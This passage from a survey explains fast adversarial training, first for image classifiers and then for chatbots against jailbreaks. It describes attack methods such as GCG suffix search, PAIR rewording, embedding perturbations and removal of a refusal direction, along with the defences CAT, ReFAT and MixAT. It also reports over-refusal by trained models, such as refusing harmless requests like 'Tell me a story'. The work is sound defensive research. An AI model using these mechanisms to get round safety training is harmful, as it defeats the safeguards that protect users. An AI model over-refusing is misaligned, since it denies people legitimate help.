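This number is n if n pixels have equally strong gradients and the rest have none. The method lowers p when a few pixels dominate the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari report competitive robustness without added noise or a penalty. The method still needs to be compared with PGD at equal training time to show how much robustness it loses by using smaller perturbations.

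### How to judge a claim of parity

1. **Test attack.** Look for results from the full AutoAttack set on the whole test set. A lead of one or two points under PGD isn't enough, since LIET and FGSM-SDI both lost such a lead under AutoAttack.
2. **Training conditions.** The PGD baseline should have the same weight averaging, label smoothing, data augmentation and checkpoint selection as the fast method. The paper should also state the number of PGD steps and their length.
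3. **Strength of the baseline.** For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well-trained PGD-10 reaches about 48% under AutoAttack without averaging, and the benchmark's averaged PGD reaches 50%. A much lower score suggests that the baseline needs tuning.
4. **Equal time.** Compare the method with PGD-2 to PGD-4, using steps that add up to more than the budget, and with PGD-10 for fewer epochs. Measure time and memory on the same machine, and include monitoring and any recovery steps.
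5. **Tuning effort.** Check how many settings the researchers tried and whether they chose among them on validation images. Then look for results with the same settings on a second dataset.
6. **Collapses.** Ask for each seed's score and for the raw weights' accuracy during training, not just the average of selected checkpoints. If no run out of three collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes ten clean runs to bring that limit down to 26%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.
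7. **Clean accuracy.** Compare it alongside robust accuracy, because a method can gain one by giving up the other.
8. **Intended use.** Repeat the comparison with the network, image size and budget that the finished model will have. If that is too expensive, a short PGD run from the last healthy checkpoint can at least show whether more attack steps still improve robustness.

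## Cheap training attacks for language models

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusal with a jailbreak, such as rewording the request or adding text to it. Adversarial training can help here too, by using an attack to alter harmful requests and training the model to refuse the altered versions. These attacks need much more computation than attacks on images.

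### Why text attacks cost more

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The input gradient gives a direction that would make a harmful answer more likely, but usually no token lies exactly in that direction. GCG, a standard attack, therefore uses the gradient only to suggest changes to a string it appends to the request. At each step, it runs the model on hundreds of variants of that string and keeps the best.

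R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model against GCG. It takes five steps per attack, while a full GCG attack takes about 500. Like single-step image training, it saves computation by running fewer steps of the same search.

The alternative is to attack the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model first turns tokens into. They are easier to search than tokens because PGD can change the numbers gradually. The attack may still take several steps, but each step needs one gradient instead of hundreds of trial runs.

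FreeLB (2020), which drew on free adversarial training, used embedding attacks on BERT, a language model that predates today's chatbots. But Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that perturbing embeddings mainly improved generalisation, while perturbing the input text gave better robustness.

### Ten steps in embedding space

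Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied the idea to chatbots. Their method, CAT, starts from a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y. Ten gradient steps find a perturbation δ of the embeddings that makes ŷ more likely. Each token's vector can move only a small distance, about 5% of the average embedding length for Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Training then minimises

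$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on helpful answers y_u to ordinary requests x_u, because otherwise it could learn to refuse everything. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary requests and instead discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

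The table shows the computation for each method, with forward and backward passes counted separately.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks in the whole run | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Total passes, including weight updates | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |

Xhonneux and colleagues say that CAPO needs 299 times less computation than R2D2, and CAT 708 times less. Each attack takes 128.5 times less computation because the search space is easier, and the rest of the saving comes from running fewer attacks.

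Actual training costs differ much less. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training Zephyr-7B, another open model, costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. The R2D2 estimate uses the R2D2 developers' figure of 128 GPU-hours. Xhonneux and colleagues' timing of R2D2 would imply about 870 GPU-hours for the full run, so their comparison probably overstates the compute R2D2 needs in practice.

### Does the robustness carry over to text?

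In adversarial training for images, the test attack usually has the same perturbation budget as the training attack. In CAT, the training and test attacks hardly overlap. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, and an attacker who rewrites a request changes it far more than the training perturbations do. CAT is useful only if robustness to small embedding changes also protects against these larger changes in the text.

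Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on 40 harmful requests. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request.

| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B with CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B with CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
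| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

The robustness from CAT transfers well to GCG attacks but less reliably to attacks that reword the request. With only 40 requests, even a measured attack success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

The embedding attack seems to cause the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the CAPO training without perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points. They report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 matches a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma.

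Independent tests confirm part of the result. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained six models with CAT and tested each against six attacks. The attack success rate fell in 35 of the 36 model-attack pairs. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4% and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%.

Fu and Wang also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove an upper bound on the error of a simplified transformer, without nonlinear attention, under input attacks. The bound falls as the embedding perturbations in training get larger. But their model builds in some transfer from embedding perturbations to input attacks, because a small change to the input can only change the embeddings by a limited amount. This limit doesn't hold when an attacker rewrites a sentence.

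CAT looks much weaker when an attacker can try several methods. *MixAT* counts a request as broken if asking directly or using any of six attacks succeeds, the same principle as in AutoAttack. By this measure, CAT lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B only from 90% to 82.5%. The true rate may be higher, since the attacks were not designed to break CAT. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks adapted to each defence fully or substantially broke 12 well-known language-model defences.

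### Removing one internal direction

An attack can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Training against such attacks is called latent adversarial training (LAT), which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as a more general form of adversarial training. LAT usually still uses gradient steps to search for a perturbation.

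Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced the search with a fixed operation. Their method, ReFAT, has three steps:

1. At each layer, average the activations for 32 harmful requests and for 32 harmless ones. The difference between the averages is the refusal direction r.
2. While training on harmful requests, remove this direction from the activations h in a share of cases:

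$$h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h),\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

3. Train the model to refuse anyway, and recompute r every four updates, because it changes with the weights.

This removes much of the signal the model normally uses to recognize harmful requests, so it has to learn to use other signals. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

The imitation is accurate only if text attacks change the model's activations in a similar way. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of successful attack all shifted the activations in roughly the opposite direction to r. When they restored the activations along r to their usual level for harmful requests, nearly all the attacks stopped working, which is good evidence that the shift helps the attacks succeed.

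Their claim that removing r approximates the worst possible perturbation is less convincing. They compared r with 99 random directions and found that r from the last few layers was usually among the most harmful. But random directions are a weak baseline in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search could find a more harmful perturbation.

The table gives their results for Mistral-7B. Passes are per training example, and the last column shows how often the model answered requests from the XSTest test that sound risky but are harmless.

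| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 63.5% | 69.7% | 92.4% |
| Refusals, no attack | 1 | 1 | 57.5% | 43.4% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 80.0% |
| CAT | 11 | 11 | 19.9% | 45.7% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 | 16.6% | 21.8% | 88.4% |

ReFAT has the lowest attack success here and uses about a ninth as many passes as CAT, but on Llama-3-8B, CAT and LAT resisted GCG slightly better than ReFAT did. ReFAT's advantage on harmless requests may partly come from its training data, which included 150 XSTest examples. Ordinary refusal training on the same data also scored 88.4%, so removing the refusal direction didn't make the model refuse more harmless requests.

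ReFAT still failed on some attacks that moved the conversation into another language or very informal English. Yu and colleagues blame the narrow set of requests used to find the refusal direction. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, say that adversarially trained models in general still fail when someone translates a request or makes a simple change to its wording, because the training requests cover too little of what people might write. To address this, they generate more varied requests with another kind of language model and perturb those during training. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

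Running the attack on a smaller model also saves computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) computes perturbations on a pruned copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons in some layers. The tests cover language models that classify text, so it is unclear how well the method works for open-ended answers.

### Starting from real text

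*MixAT* combines text changes with embedding perturbations. It runs the CAT attack from a reworded harmful request in half of the training batches and from the original request in the other half. Rewording takes little compute because a language model can do it without a long search like GCG's.

The table shows how often at least one attack succeeded.

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
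|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded text only | 77.5% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Both, in separate batches | 22.5% | 37.5% | – | – |
| MixAT | 15% | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 7.5% | 15% | 5% | – |

Training on embedding attacks or text attacks alone gives little protection, but training on both gives much more. Perturbing the embeddings of the reworded text works better than alternating between the two attacks. Embedding attacks therefore seem to be a useful addition to text attacks rather than a full replacement.

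Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost about $11, less than with CAT, but only because MixAT used 300 updates instead of 760. Each MixAT update took about 50% longer. Adding GCG to a tenth of the training mix raised training time on the same graphics card from about 2 hours to 16, even with a shortened GCG attack.

Attacks also have to be updated as the model trains. When the researchers computed all the attacks in advance on the model before adversarial training, the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

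### Harmless requests and answer quality

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly against jailbreaks, so attack results mean little without tests on harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had partly taught Zephyr-7B to refuse requests because of how they were phrased. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered some harmful requests that were phrased more politely. It answered only 42.5% of 40 plainly harmless requests.

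Common benchmarks can miss this problem because they often leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as part of a conversation. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions, Zephyr-7B with CAT refused 217, and the original model refused none.

*MixAT* reports heavy over-refusal on the harmless requests in XSTest. The undefended models answered at least 98% of them, but 42–52% after CAT. After MixAT training, Zephyr-7B answered 74%, but the three other models answered only 40–47%. The paper's claim of a better balance between robustness and usefulness is therefore doubtful for anyone who needs the model to answer sensitive but legitimate questions.

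These results depend strongly on the training and test setup. Yu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B with CAT answered 96.6% of harmless XSTest requests, while *MixAT* reports 48.4%. The PAIR attack succeeded 16.1% of the time against the first version and 70.0% against the second. The groups used different training runs, test requests and judging methods, so scores for the same defence aren't comparable across papers.

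Answers can also get worse even when exam scores barely change. Fu and Wang used a language model to judge answers against those of an older reference model. Mistral-7B won 91% of the comparisons before CAT and 16% afterwards, while Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 91% to 77%. Xhonneux and colleagues saw a drop of less than four points on one multiple-choice exam, possibly because such exams don't measure how well a model writes.

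Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty that makes the singular values of the embedding matrix more equal. It raised Mistral-7B's win rate to 29%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 46% to 30%. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT. That change might explain some of the gain, but Fu and Wang didn't test it separately.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacks of CAT, CAPO and MixAT but gives more weight to examples with a high loss. An example with loss L has a weight proportional to exp(L/τ), so at τ = 1, raising the loss by 2 makes an example count about seven times as much. For Mistral-7B with CAPO, this lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. One version of Llama-3-8B reached 0% but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

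Activation attacks require a similar balance in strength. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) warns that attacks that are too strong distort the model's internal representations and can degrade its answers, while attacks that are too weak teach it little. In the *MixAT* tests, one LAT version of Zephyr-7B scored 31.7% on an easy science exam, down from 81.0%. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes LAT without a fixed harmful answer as the attack's target and reports better robustness with no loss of usefulness.

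### Is there catastrophic overfitting?

No one seems to have reported catastrophic overfitting, the failure seen with FGSM, in this kind of training. But few experiments could have produced it, because most methods take several attack steps and ReFAT takes none.

The closest test is a small experiment by Xhonneux and colleagues, who trained Gemma-2B with CAPO using one full-size step instead of ten. By their count, this cuts the passes per example from 24 to 6. One-step training lowered GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. The gap between the two methods is only four requests out of 40, and the one-step model lost slightly more accuracy on general exams.

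This result doesn't rule out a collapse. GCG uses gradients to choose its candidates, so gradient masking could weaken it as well. The experiment didn't include PAIR, which doesn't use gradients. It also didn't include a ten-step embedding attack on the one-step model, which would have been the most direct test.

Xhonneux and colleagues checked the multi-step models for masked gradients. When they removed the limit on the size of the embedding perturbation, the attack succeeded on every model, so the gradients could still guide an attack. The result also shows a limit of the defence, since anyone who can run a model on their own computer can change its embeddings directly instead of finding a text attack.
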